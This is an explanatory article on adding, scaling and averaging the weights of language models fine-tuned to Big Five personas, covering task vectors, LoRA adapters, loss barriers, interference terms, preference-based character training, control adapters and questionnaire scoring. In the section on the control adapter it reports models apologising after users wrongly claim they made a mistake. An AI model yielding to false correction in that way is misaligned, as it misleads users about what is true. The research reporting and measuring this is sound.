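# Interpolating and merging the weights of language models fine-tuned to different personas

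## What it means to add, scale and average fine-tuned weights

A language model produces text one fragment at a time by passing numbers through a long chain of multiplications and simple non-linear steps. The multipliers are the model's weights, and the models in most persona experiments have several billion of them. Training adjusts the weights many thousands of times so that the model gives a higher probability to the fragment that came next in its training text. Fine-tuning briefly continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of examples.

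Fine-tuning can give a model a persona, which is a recognisable pattern of traits, values and manner in its answers. Most chat models will adopt a character when prompted, but a model fine-tuned to a persona shows it without that prompting because its weights have changed. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number, so anyone can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. They can then double or halve the difference, flip its sign, or add it to the difference from another persona, all without further training. Whether the resulting model has the expected persona depends on how the network's behaviour changes as its weights change.

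### Traits and adapters

Most of the experiments take their traits from the Big Five, a scheme from personality psychology that places people on five scales. Openness goes with imagination, originality and insight. Conscientiousness means being organised, disciplined and attentive to detail, where a low scorer improvises and plans little. Extraversion covers enthusiasm, sociability, talkativeness and confidence. Agreeableness covers trust, altruism and kindness. Neuroticism shows as sadness, moodiness and emotional instability. (The conscientiousness wording comes from *PERSONA* (2026) and the rest from *Identity-Driven Hierarchical Role-Playing Agents* (2024), both of which apply the scheme to language models.)

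In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion weights, separately toward the high and low ends of five personality scales. This produced ten fine-tunes, each trained on 10,000 example dialogues. They gave each model a standard personality questionnaire and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5. On extraversion, the original model scored 2.80, the high fine-tune 4.48 and the low one 1.95. On agreeableness, the original scored 4.24, which left the high fine-tune little room to increase. It scored 4.69, and the low one scored 1.33.

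Training a full copy of a model for every persona takes a lot of compute, and keeping all the copies takes a lot of storage. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual remedy, the low-rank adapter. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices per layer, $B$ and $A$, whose product $\Delta W = BA$ is the change to that layer's weight matrix $W$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full change has about 16.8 million entries, while two factors of rank 8 (one 4,096 by 8, the other 8 by 4,096) have 65,536 in total. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

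*Persona Cartography* (2026) treats a persona as a position in the space of Big Five traits. For each trait, it trains one adapter to raise the trait and another to lower it. Most of the adapters have rank 64, but even rank-1 adapters shifted the trait strongly.

Scaling an adapter means scaling the product $BA$. Halving both $B$ and $A$ quarters the edit, and flipping the sign of both leaves it unchanged. Adding two adapters likewise means adding their products, $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, because $(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)$ also contains the mixed terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which belong to neither persona.

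### The arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave these operations their name and their present form. Earlier researchers had already moved a model part of the way from its starting weights towards a fine-tune. Ilharco and colleagues also went past the ends of that line, and combined the changes from different fine-tunes. Their basic object is the weight difference, which they call a task vector and which Sun and colleagues, for traits, call a personality vector:

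$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}}$$

$\theta$ is a list of all the weights in a model. A model with two weights is enough to show every operation. Suppose the starting model has weights $(1.0,\ 2.0)$, an extraverted fine-tune A has weights $(1.4,\ 1.9)$, and a conscientious fine-tune B has weights $(0.9,\ 2.3)$. Subtracting the starting weights from each gives $\tau_A = (0.4,\ -0.1)$ and $\tau_B = (-0.1,\ 0.3)$.

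| Operation | Formula | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling down, α = 0.5 | $\theta_{\text{start}} + 0.5\,\tau_A$ | (1.2, 1.95) |
| Scaling up, α = 1.5 | $\theta_{\text{start}} + 1.5\,\tau_A$ | (1.6, 1.85) |
| Negation, α = −1 | $\theta_{\text{start}} - \tau_A$ | (0.6, 2.1) |
| Addition | $\theta_{\text{start}} + \tau_A + \tau_B$ | (1.3, 2.2) |
| Interpolation, halfway from A to B | $0.5\,\theta_A + 0.5\,\theta_B$ | (1.15, 2.1) |

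The scaling coefficient α gives the starting model at 0 and the fine-tune at 1. Values between are interpolation, and values below 0 or above 1 are extrapolation, so negation is extrapolation backwards through the start. The last row hides something that is easy to miss. For any λ between 0 and 1,

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B = \theta_{\text{start}} + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_A + \lambda\,\tau_B .$$

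Averaging the weights of two persona fine-tunes is the same as adding half of each one's weight difference to the starting model. If behaviour follows the same arithmetic, averaging an extraverted model and a conscientious one produces half of each trait's increase over the starting model, and producing both increases in full requires adding both differences in full.

Ilharco and colleagues came closest to testing a persona when they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on online comments with high toxicity scores. The fine-tuned model wrote toxic text 57% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the original. Subtracting the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights from the original weights reduced the rate to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Using a random vector of the same size left both measures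 at the original model's values, so the effect depended on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested addition mostly on image classifiers. Adding the weight differences for two tasks gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. With all eight tasks, the best model kept 91.2%. These tasks have right answers, and the results don't guarantee that manner or temperament will add up in the same way. Every fine-tune in these experiments also started from the same pre-trained weights as the model it was added to, and the results depend heavily on that condition.

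### Why a straight line can work

It is surprising that adding, scaling and averaging weights works, because a network is a long composition of non-linear functions, and there is no obvious reason why a point halfway between two good sets of weights should also be good. Researchers study the question through the loss, which training reduces. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text, on average. Researchers measure the loss at points along the straight line between two models and check whether it rises in between.

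Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the hump in image classifiers. They took one network, made two copies, trained the copies on the same data in different random orders, and tested 30 evenly spaced blends of the results. When the copies separated at the very beginning of training, the error of the blends rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. When the copies first shared a stretch of training, the hump disappeared. For one small network 3% of training was enough, and for a larger one on the ImageNet photo collection it took 20%. Frankle and colleagues call two such networks linearly mode connected. In terms of loss, the height of the barrier between two models is

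$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big),$$

which is still the definition in *BUMP* (2026). It assumes that the two endpoints have about the same loss. Two persona fine-tunes often do not, since a warm model predicts warm dialogue better than a cold one does. If the losses are 1.0 and 2.0 and the path climbs steadily from one to the other, the formula reports a barrier of 0.5 where there is no hump at all. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, subtract the larger of the two endpoint losses instead, and on their version the same path has a barrier of zero.

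Fine-tunes of one pre-trained model share far more than 3% of their training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared pairs of image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights and generally found no barrier between them. Its explanation is that pre-training leads the weights into a wide, flat basin of low loss, and they stay there during fine-tuning.

The size of the change matters too. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the midpoint of two models:

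$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big) \;\le\; \frac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2 .$$

$K$ is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change as the weights change. The worst possible penalty for averaging two fine-tunes grows with the square of the distance, so if both move half as far from the start, it falls to a quarter. Ilharco and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. Raising the learning rate, the size of each training step, hurt the combined models more than it hurt the individual fine-tunes.

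Averaging the weights of models trained independently from scratch usually fails, for a reason that has little to do with what the models can do. Consider a network with two hidden units and two weights, $f(x) = \max(0, b_1x) + \max(0, b_2x)$. It computes the absolute value of $x$ with weights $(1, -1)$ and also with weights $(-1, 1)$, which swap the roles of the two units. The average of the two sets of weights is $(0, 0)$, which outputs zero for every input. A layer of ten hidden units can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that training treats these orderings alike, so independent runs end up with different ones and averaging blends unrelated parts.

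One can try to correct the mismatch by reordering the units of one model to match the other before averaging. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies this matching to independently trained language models. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that straight low-loss paths commonly appear in two settings, when the models' units have been matched and when the models share an early stretch of training. Persona fine-tunes of a single model already share its pre-training, so each hidden unit starts fine-tuning with the role it learned there and mostly keeps it.

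That is a good reason to expect a clear path, but it does not guarantee one. The cleanest evidence comes from image models. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) caution that linear connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision, and cite work in which language models that were not linearly connected generalised from their training data in different ways. They also construct cases in which the barrier between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily high. It is therefore worth measuring the path between two language models when a method relies on it. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), for example, relies on such a path to blend an ordinary chat model with one that reasons at length.

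### What a flat loss leaves open

If the loss stays low along the path from one persona's weights to the other's, all the blends are competent models of text. We can infer very little about their character from this, because a cheerful reply and a flat one can both be correct and in good English. A model that always replies cheerfully may have the same loss on encyclopaedia articles as one that always replies flatly.

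The persona can change at any pace along the line from the starting model to the fine-tune while the loss stays level. For example, if the log-odds of a cheerful reply rise linearly from −7 at the starting model to +3 at the fine-tune, the probability of a cheerful reply is 0.1% at the start, 12% at the halfway point and 95% at the end. The probability rises unevenly even though the log-odds are linear and the path has no loss barrier. Real trait scores can also saturate or jump.

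Loss is a poor guide here for a more general reason. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) expands the loss around a fine-tuned model and drops the linear term, because training has brought the slope there to about zero. The change in loss then grows with the square of the distance from that model. A trait score such as extraversion still has a slope there, because training did not stop at the most extraverted model possible. A small step away from the fine-tuned model therefore changes the trait score in proportion to the step but hardly changes the loss.

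### Additivity and interference

To predict behaviour, then, one has to work with a behaviour score directly. Let $s(\theta)$ be the average extraversion rating that a model with weights $\theta$ earns over a fixed set of prompts, averaged also over the randomness in its answers. Now apply two edits at once, with strengths α and β, and expand the score around the starting model. Write $g$ for the gradient of $s$ at the start (how fast the score changes with each weight) and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives (how those rates themselves change):

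$$s(\theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\tau_A + \beta\tau_B) \approx s(\theta_{\text{start}}) + \alpha\, g^\top\tau_A + \beta\, g^\top\tau_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\tau_A^\top H\tau_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\,\tau_B^\top H\tau_B + \alpha\beta\,\tau_A^\top H\tau_B .$$

If we keep only the terms with $g$, all of persona arithmetic follows. Doubling α doubles the effect, a negative α reverses it, and the combined effect of two edits is exactly the sum of their separate effects.

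Even when the effects of the edits add, the conscientiousness edit may well change the extraversion score, by $\beta\,g^\top\tau_B$. This side effect is awkward but predictable from the conscientiousness edit alone.

The terms in $\alpha^2$ and $\beta^2$ bend each trait's own response, and they too show up when one tests each edit alone. Only the last term needs both edits. To isolate it, score four models (the start, the start with A, the start with B, and the start with both) and compute

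$$s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_{\text{start}} \approx \alpha\beta\,\tau_A^\top H\tau_B .$$

Everything else cancels. This leftover is interference: the departure of a combined edit's effect from the sum of the separate effects.

In the two-weight model, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the distances of the two weights from their starting values, and let the score be $3 + 2u_1 + u_2 - u_1u_2$. Edit A alone gives 3.74, a gain of 0.74, and edit B alone gives 3.13, a gain of 0.13. If the gains added, the pair would score 3.87. It actually scores 3.74, at $u = (0.3,\ 0.2)$, because interference of −0.13 cancels B's entire gain. Halving both edits cuts the interference to a quarter, about −0.03, but only halves the first-order effects, which is enough to make small edits add more accurately than large ones.

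The sign of the cross term is not fixed. *DisTaC* (2025) runs the same kind of expansion on the loss of two merged tasks and finds that there, too, the term can help or hurt. Nor is it enough that two weight differences point in unrelated directions. Ilharco and colleagues found that theirs were close to orthogonal and speculated that this was why they could add them with so little interference. But the cross term is $\tau_A^\top H\tau_B$, with $H$ in the middle. In the toy model the edits $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are exactly orthogonal, and their interference is −1. Orthogonality helps when the score curves about equally in all directions, and there is no general reason why it should. (Merging methods such as TIES and DARE thin out the weight differences before adding them, in order to reduce such clashes.)

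*Persona Cartography* added together two persona adapters, one that lowers conscientiousness and one that raises extraversion, on the same Llama model that Sun and colleagues used. The combined model was about as conscientious as the model with only the first adapter, and about as extraverted as the model with only the second. Its scores on the other three traits, which neither adapter was meant to change, were harder to predict. One pair of adapters on one model can't establish a rule, but this pattern is what we would expect if the first-order term is large for the intended traits and small for the others, so that a modest cross term is easy to see only in the others.

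The first-order term explains only part of the success of task arithmetic. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this on image models by replacing each network with its first-order expansion and repeating the additions with the same fine-tuned weights. Accuracy dropped significantly on every task. However, the linearised models kept their tasks better separated, retaining a larger share of their own single-task accuracy after addition and forgetting more cleanly after subtraction. The higher-order terms therefore improve accuracy but also cause interference. The first-order account doesn't fully describe the mechanism, but it is a useful approximation near the starting weights.

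### Weight edits and activation shifts

Another family of methods leaves the weights alone and alters the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it reads and writes. In activation steering a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer each time the model runs, and the answers shift towards a trait. The two kinds of edit are close relatives. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, then changing the matrix gives

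$$(W + \Delta W)\,h = Wh + \Delta W h ,$$

which is the old output plus a shift of $\Delta W h$. For a single layer of this kind the match is exact. The catch is that the shift depends on $h$, whereas a steering vector is the same for every input.

Inside a real transformer layer, the match between weight changes and activation shifts holds only to first order, for small changes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derived it for the gated block that most current models use. A small shift in the block's input and a small change in its weights produce effects of the same form, except that changing the block's final matrix adds a term that a shift after the block can supply but a shift at the input cannot. Another difference remains because each block adds its result to a copy of its input. In their analysis, a change to the block's output weights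 alters only the result, while a linear adjustment after the addition has to alter the result and the copied input together.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, carried the idea through a whole network. They treat the activations at a layer as a function of the adapter strengths $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and expand around zero:

$$h'(x, s) \approx h(x) + \sum_k s_k\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s_k}(x, 0) .$$

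Each derivative is the shift that one adapter causes per unit of strength, and the shifts from several adapters add together. The second derivatives bound the error, as $H$ does for a behaviour score. Kunda and colleagues get a fixed steering vector by averaging each derivative over many prompts, which discards anything specific to one prompt.

They tried this with three style adapters (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on three small models. When they summed the adapters, the models showed the requested styles 78.2% of the time. With steering vectors from the same adapters, the rate was 42.6%, still well above the 30.3% for the best conventional steering method. The gap between the first two figures overstates how badly the approximation fails, because the summed adapters changed every layer and the steering vectors were applied at only one.

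## Training persona fine-tunes that can be combined

A model fine-tuned on warm, chatty dialogues learns warmth and whatever else the dialogues have in common, such as their length, their layout or a habit of speaking in the first person. The weight difference includes all of this. Suppose two persona fine-tunes have weight differences $p + a$ and $p + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the components for the two traits and $p$ is a shared component from the training method. Their sum is $2p + a + b$, so the combined model gets each trait once but the shared component twice, or five times if five personas are added.

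The size of $p$ depends on the training recipe. Sun and colleagues trained models to imitate example dialogues. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues trained theirs mainly to prefer one answer over another, and the resulting weight differences have a noticeably different geometry.

### Imitating dialogues

Sun and colleagues trained on Big5-Chat, a dataset of 100,000 dialogues that covers the high and low ends of all five traits equally. They used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in the example answers. The main alternative was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They chose supervised fine-tuning because Li and colleagues, who built the dataset, had found it better at imparting personality traits.

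Sun and colleagues ran the recipe on Llama and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. Each fine-tune passed over its 10,000 dialogues three times, making roughly 470 weight updates for Llama and 940 for Qwen. The learning rates were low, at 0.000005 and 0.00001. This is sensible for weights that will later be merged, because Ilharco and colleagues found that high learning rates hurt merged models most. Training one persona took about 40 minutes on two A100 GPUs, so a full set of ten takes less than seven hours.

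For all five traits, the Llama models earned these scores on the 1-to-5 questionnaire:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fine-tune | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Low fine-tune | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

All ten fine-tunes shifted their trait in the intended direction, but the high and low versions of a trait shifted it by very different amounts. The low-openness model lost 2.18 points and the high-openness model gained only 0.76, because the original model's openness score, like its agreeableness score, had little room to rise. The neuroticism scores are harder to explain, since the high fine-tune gained 1.81 points while the low one lost only 0.37, even though it could have fallen by 1.57.

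Sun and colleagues also compared the activations of the fine-tuned and original Llama models. While the models answered the questionnaire, their activations differed more in the deeper layers. When the original model was prompted to adopt the same personality, the similarity between the two models' activations stayed above 0.90 at every layer. The fine-tuned and original models hardly differed on school mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that the original model could already represent these traits and that the fine-tuning mostly brings them out.

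### Choosing between two written answers

Baines and colleagues adapted an existing method, Open Character Training. It starts from a constitution, a short first-person description of the character. Each of their constitutions describes an assistant that is like someone who scores high on a trait, is unlike someone who scores low on it, and does not vary on the other four traits. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, uses the constitution to write answers to everyday questions, such as how to stop missing deadlines at work. They then use DPO to train an adapter on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to reject.

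The last stage is supervised fine-tuning on reflections the adapted model writes about its own character and conversations it holds with itself. The aim is for the model to describe itself as having the trait as well as act on it.

The main change Baines and colleagues made was to have the teacher write the rejected answer as well as the chosen one. The obvious source for the rejected answer is the student, the model in training, answering in its ordinary manner. They found that using the teacher for both gave a cleaner direction, reduced correlations between traits, and helped amplifiers and suppressors push a trait in opposite directions.

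The mathematics of DPO suggests why. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(k\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the same for the starting model, $k$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the start of training the two models are identical and the bracket is zero. The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction

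$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x).$$

Anything that raises the probability of both answers equally cancels. As a simplification, write $t + h$ for the gradient of the teacher's high-trait answer and $t - h$ for its low-trait answer. Here $t$ stands for everything the teacher's answers share, such as length and phrasing, and $h$ for the trait. Write $s$ for the gradient of the student's own answer. The first steps are then:

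| Training method | Amplifier | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the teacher's answer | $t + h$ | $t - h$ |
| Prefer the teacher's answer to the student's | $(t - s) + h$ | $(t - s) - h$ |
| Prefer one teacher answer to the other | $2h$ | $-2h$ |

When the student writes the rejected answers, both adapters learn to write like the teacher and unlike the student, which is unrelated to the trait. Having the teacher write both answers removes this shared change, so the two adapters start training in exactly opposite directions. Real pairs are messier, and even with ideal ones the directions are exactly opposite only at the first step.

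The pairs can't cancel the teacher's biases about personality. If the teacher associates extraversion with agreeableness, its extraverted answers will also be friendlier, and the friendliness becomes part of $h$. Baines and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why their adapters also shift traits they were not meant to change. Adapters trained with a different teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, behaved essentially the same, but the two teachers may have similar biases.

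*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) removes the gap between teacher and student in another way. The teacher is the same model as the student, but with the adapter switched off and the constitution in its prompt. The student's adapter is trained to reproduce the effect of that prompt without the constitution in context. Because the teacher and student share vocabulary and phrasing, the adapter doesn't have to learn another model's style. It may still learn the effects that any long character prompt has on a model, whatever the character.

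Baines and colleagues trained adapters on six chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion weights, and Gemma-3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each of the ten Llama adapters shifted its target trait more than any other. The evidence on the other five models is more limited because most of it comes from a multiple-choice personality test and a general-knowledge test.

They also tried the recipe on a model trained only on text from before 1930, and it failed at first. The model's training data contained no AI assistants, and it handled modern phrasing poorly. They rewrote the constitutions for "a correspondent of the year 1928" and put the training questions into period English. Some adapters then worked, including the one for low conscientiousness, but others did not, and the text was less coherent than a modern model's. A constitution evidently works best when it describes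 a character that the starting model can already recognise.

### Comparing the weight differences

One can compare two fine-tunes directly by listing every entry of each weight difference as one long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\tau_A, \tau_B) = \frac{\tau_A \cdot \tau_B}{\lVert\tau_A\rVert\,\lVert\tau_B\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random vectors with eight billion entries typically have a cosine of about 0.00001 in absolute value, so even small values can be far from what chance would produce.

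Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 among all ten of their personality vectors. This includes the high and low versions of the same trait, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. Their explanation is a shared component: every fine-tune learned to hold a conversation with a personality, and the vectors overlap in the weights that do this. (They give the same explanation for a side effect of subtracting a vector, which makes the model worse at conversation generally.)

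The simplified gradients above give a feel for the size of such a component. Suppose that a high vector is $t + h$ and a low vector is $t - h$, with $t$ and $h$ perpendicular. Their cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert h\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

For this to equal 0.3, the shared part must make up 65% of each vector's squared length. Real vectors will not split so neatly, but quite possibly most of a personality vector has little to do with the trait it is named after.

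By contrast, Baines and colleagues found that every amplifier had a negative cosine with the suppressor of the same trait. They also ran a principal component analysis on the ten Llama adapters and the unmodified model to find the directions along which these varied most. Along each of the first four directions, amplifiers lay on one side of the unmodified model and their suppressors on the other. Adapters trained without the teacher-written pairs did not show this.

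That last comparison is the best evidence that the pairs themselves matter. The contrast with Sun and colleagues is weaker evidence because the studies also used different data, and Baines and colleagues trained low-rank adapters while Sun and colleagues subtracted full sets of weights.

More evidence comes from *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft whose results may still change. It trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B in two stages, most of them for single adjectives that psychologists use to mark the Big Five traits. After the first stage, preference training on teacher-written pairs, adapters for opposite ends of a trait had an average cosine similarity of −0.08, compared with +0.24 for adapters at the same end. After the second stage, self-reflection, the average for opposite ends rose to +0.12. This stage added a direction common to all 134 adapters,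 which accounted for 15% of each adapter's squared length.

The project then added only this common direction to the original model. The model stopped offering options and advice and began to speak in the first person, in character, about its own feelings. The share of such answers rose from zero to 46%. Preference training had produced a smaller shared direction with a similar effect. The self-reflection stage is still useful, because for eight of ten trait directions the full recipe changed behaviour more than preference training alone. But it also brings back some of the shared component that the teacher-written pairs had removed, so anyone combining several personas has to weigh stronger traits against a larger shared component.

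### What the geometry leaves open

Two fine-tunes can behave differently even when their vectors have a high cosine similarity. Sun and colleagues' high-extraversion and low-extraversion vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.3, yet the first raised the extraversion score by 1.68 points and the second lowered it by 0.85. This can happen because cosine similarity counts every weight equally, while the trait score depends on some combinations of weights far more than on others.

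A low cosine can be just as misleading, because adapters trained for the same persona can appear unrelated. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters* contains four adapters trained on the same 450 examples with the same settings, except for the random seed. Their lengths agree to within 1%, but the average cosine between them is about 0.12, and the model card describes them as independent solutions. Their average cosine with adapters that lower neuroticism is about 0.03.

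Much of this comes from how adapters are initialized. In the product $BA$, the matrix $B$ usually starts at zero and $A$ at random values. Early in training $A$ hardly changes, so an adapter of rank $r$ can only use the $r$ input directions set by its random $A$. Two random sets of $r$ directions in a space of $d$ dimensions overlap by about $r/d$, so two runs trained toward exactly the same weight change will have a cosine of only about $r/d$.

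In the 134-adapter project, $r$ was 64 and $d$ was 2,560, which predicts a cosine of 0.025. The project retrained 40 traits from a second random start, and the average cosine between the two versions of a trait was 0.018, according to *Weight-space geometry*, a page of the project's notes. Each of the 40 new adapters was still closer to the original adapter for its own trait than to any of the other 133. The cosines between traits were also almost identical for the two starts, with a correlation of 0.997.

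So a cosine of 0.018 can mean near-total agreement in one study, while 0.3 means partial agreement in another. Cosines between adapters are comparable only if the adapters began from the same random $A$, which is easy to arrange in advance and impossible to fix afterwards. (The $r/d$ formula describes small updates. For rank 4 on Llama it predicts about 0.001, well below the 0.12 on the model card, presumably because the $A$ matrices moved too.)

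Plots of principal components also need care. Baines and colleagues found that the tenth and last component separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters, and they wondered whether it captured a bias of the training pipeline. It may, but the separation is weak evidence of this, because any ten linearly independent vectors have the same non-zero coordinate along some direction, while the unmodified model, which sits at the origin, has zero. When they tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this component, the adapters lost their traits.

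*Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (Hussain, Italiya and colleagues, 2026) plots fifteen adapters for Mistral-7B, trained to detect personality in text. Their training data were life-story interviews with people who scored high, middling or low on each OCEAN trait. The adapters are well separated in the plot, which the researchers take as a sign that they hold trait-specific information. But adapters trained on different text would end up at different points anyway, and with only one run per condition, we can't tell from the plot how much of the spacing comes from the trait.

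### How small a persona adapter can be

Baines and colleagues trained their adapters at rank 64 because Open Character Training did, then reduced them to rank 1. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this shrinks the adapter from 524,288 numbers to 8,192. The reduction preserved both the trait shift and the model's general performance.

A rank-1 change is the product of one column $b$ and one row $a^\top$, so its effect on a layer's input $h$ is

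$$\Delta W h = b\,(a^\top h).$$

For each matrix the adapter changes, the output always shifts along the same direction $b$, and the input determines only the size of the shift. This is similar to activation steering, except that steering also fixes the size. Because the adapter has a separate $a$ and $b$ for each matrix, the persona as a whole is not a single direction in the model's activations.

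If a rank-1 adapter is really enough for a persona, that would help with merging, because the sum of ten such adapters has rank at most 10. Baines and colleagues leave open whether some traits need a higher rank than others, whether reducing the rank has side effects, and whether one could train at such a low rank from the start.

### The adapter that should have changed nothing

As well as the ten trait adapters, Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter, using the same pipeline and a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. If the pipeline added only the trait in the constitution, this adapter would not change the model's behaviour.

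Baines and colleagues tested how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apologises after a user wrongly tells it that it has made a mistake. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. On Gemma-3-27B, the control also affected how frustrated the model sounded when given an impossible puzzle. Baines and colleagues suggest that telling a model not to vary on any trait may itself produce a recognisable manner, or that some other part of the pipeline may be responsible.

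Suppose, for example, that the original model apologises wrongly 20% of the time, the control 36% and the agreeableness amplifier 40%. The amplifier is 20 percentage points above the original model but only 4 above the control, so the other 16 points would have appeared whatever trait the constitution described. Someone who compared the amplifier only with the original model would attribute all 20 points to agreeableness and conclude that agreeable models give in to pressure.

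Without a control, one can try to separate the two effects by using both ends of a trait. The average of the high and low scores, minus the original score, should give the shared change. In Sun and colleagues' results, this is +0.72 for neuroticism and −1.23 for agreeableness. The fine-tunes might share a more emotional and less accommodating manner, or the low-agreeableness data might be more extreme than the high-agreeableness data. The original model was also already near the top of the agreeableness scale, so its score had little room to rise. The ten scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A fine-tune on similar dialogues with no particular personality would have helped.

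The right control depends on the claim. A random vector of the same size, which Ilharco and colleagues used as a control, doesn't come from training, so it can't show the effects of a training recipe. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a review that raises this objection to an AI-written paper on personas in weight space. The paper had compared its persona directions with random ones, and the reviewer also wanted a control fine-tuned on general instruction data.

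The 134-adapter project used a stricter control for its claims about geometry. It swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs and trained 100 adapters on the result. This kept the same prompts and answers but removed any consistent preference to learn. The cosine similarities between these adapters did not reflect the Big Five at all, so the pattern in the adapters trained on unswapped pairs came from the preferences rather than the text alone.

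| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random vector of the same size | Any disturbance this large would do it |
| Second random seed | The result is an accident of one training run |
| Fine-tune on general instruction data | Any further training would do it |
| Same pipeline, no trait | The recipe did it, whatever the trait |
| Same pairs, half of them swapped | The prompts and answers did it without a consistent preference |

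The most important control for a claim that a trait causes a change in behaviour is an adapter trained with the same pipeline but without the trait. The control also has to match the strength of the edit. Two persona adapters at full strength add their shared component twice, so a model with both should be compared with the original model plus the control adapter at α = 2.

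## Measuring the persona of an edited model

A control adapter separates the effect of a trait from the effect of the training recipe, but the comparison is reliable only if the trait score is accurate. Studies of persona edits score traits with questionnaires, multiple-choice tests, judges that read free text, or word counts, and these methods can give conflicting scores for the same model.

### Questionnaires

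The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short self-descriptions, such as being outgoing or sometimes shy. A person rates how well each one fits on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreeing that one is shy counts against extraversion, so the scorer reverses such ratings before averaging.

Sun and colleagues ran the BFI as an interview. They told each model to imagine it was a real person, asked the items as open questions, and had GPT-4o turn the answers into ratings. Ten people also rated 400 of the answers after a training workshop. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.92 with theirs, compared with 0.85 between one person and another. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect rising linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) GPT-4o therefore rated the answers much as people did, but this doesn't show whether a model acts the way it describes itself. The interview is also unreliable when a model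 stops answering as a person. Some edited models answered that, as AIs, they had no feelings, which can produce a low neuroticism score without showing that the persona is calm.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Fusian*, used a questionnaire based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people by four pairs of opposites such as extraversion and introversion. It has 50 items per pair, with answers from 1 to 5. An answer of 1 gives two points to one pole and 2 gives it one point, while 4 and 5 give one and two points to the other pole. A neutral 3 gives nothing. The score is the target pole's share of the points:

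$$P = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{left}} + S_{\text{right}}}$$

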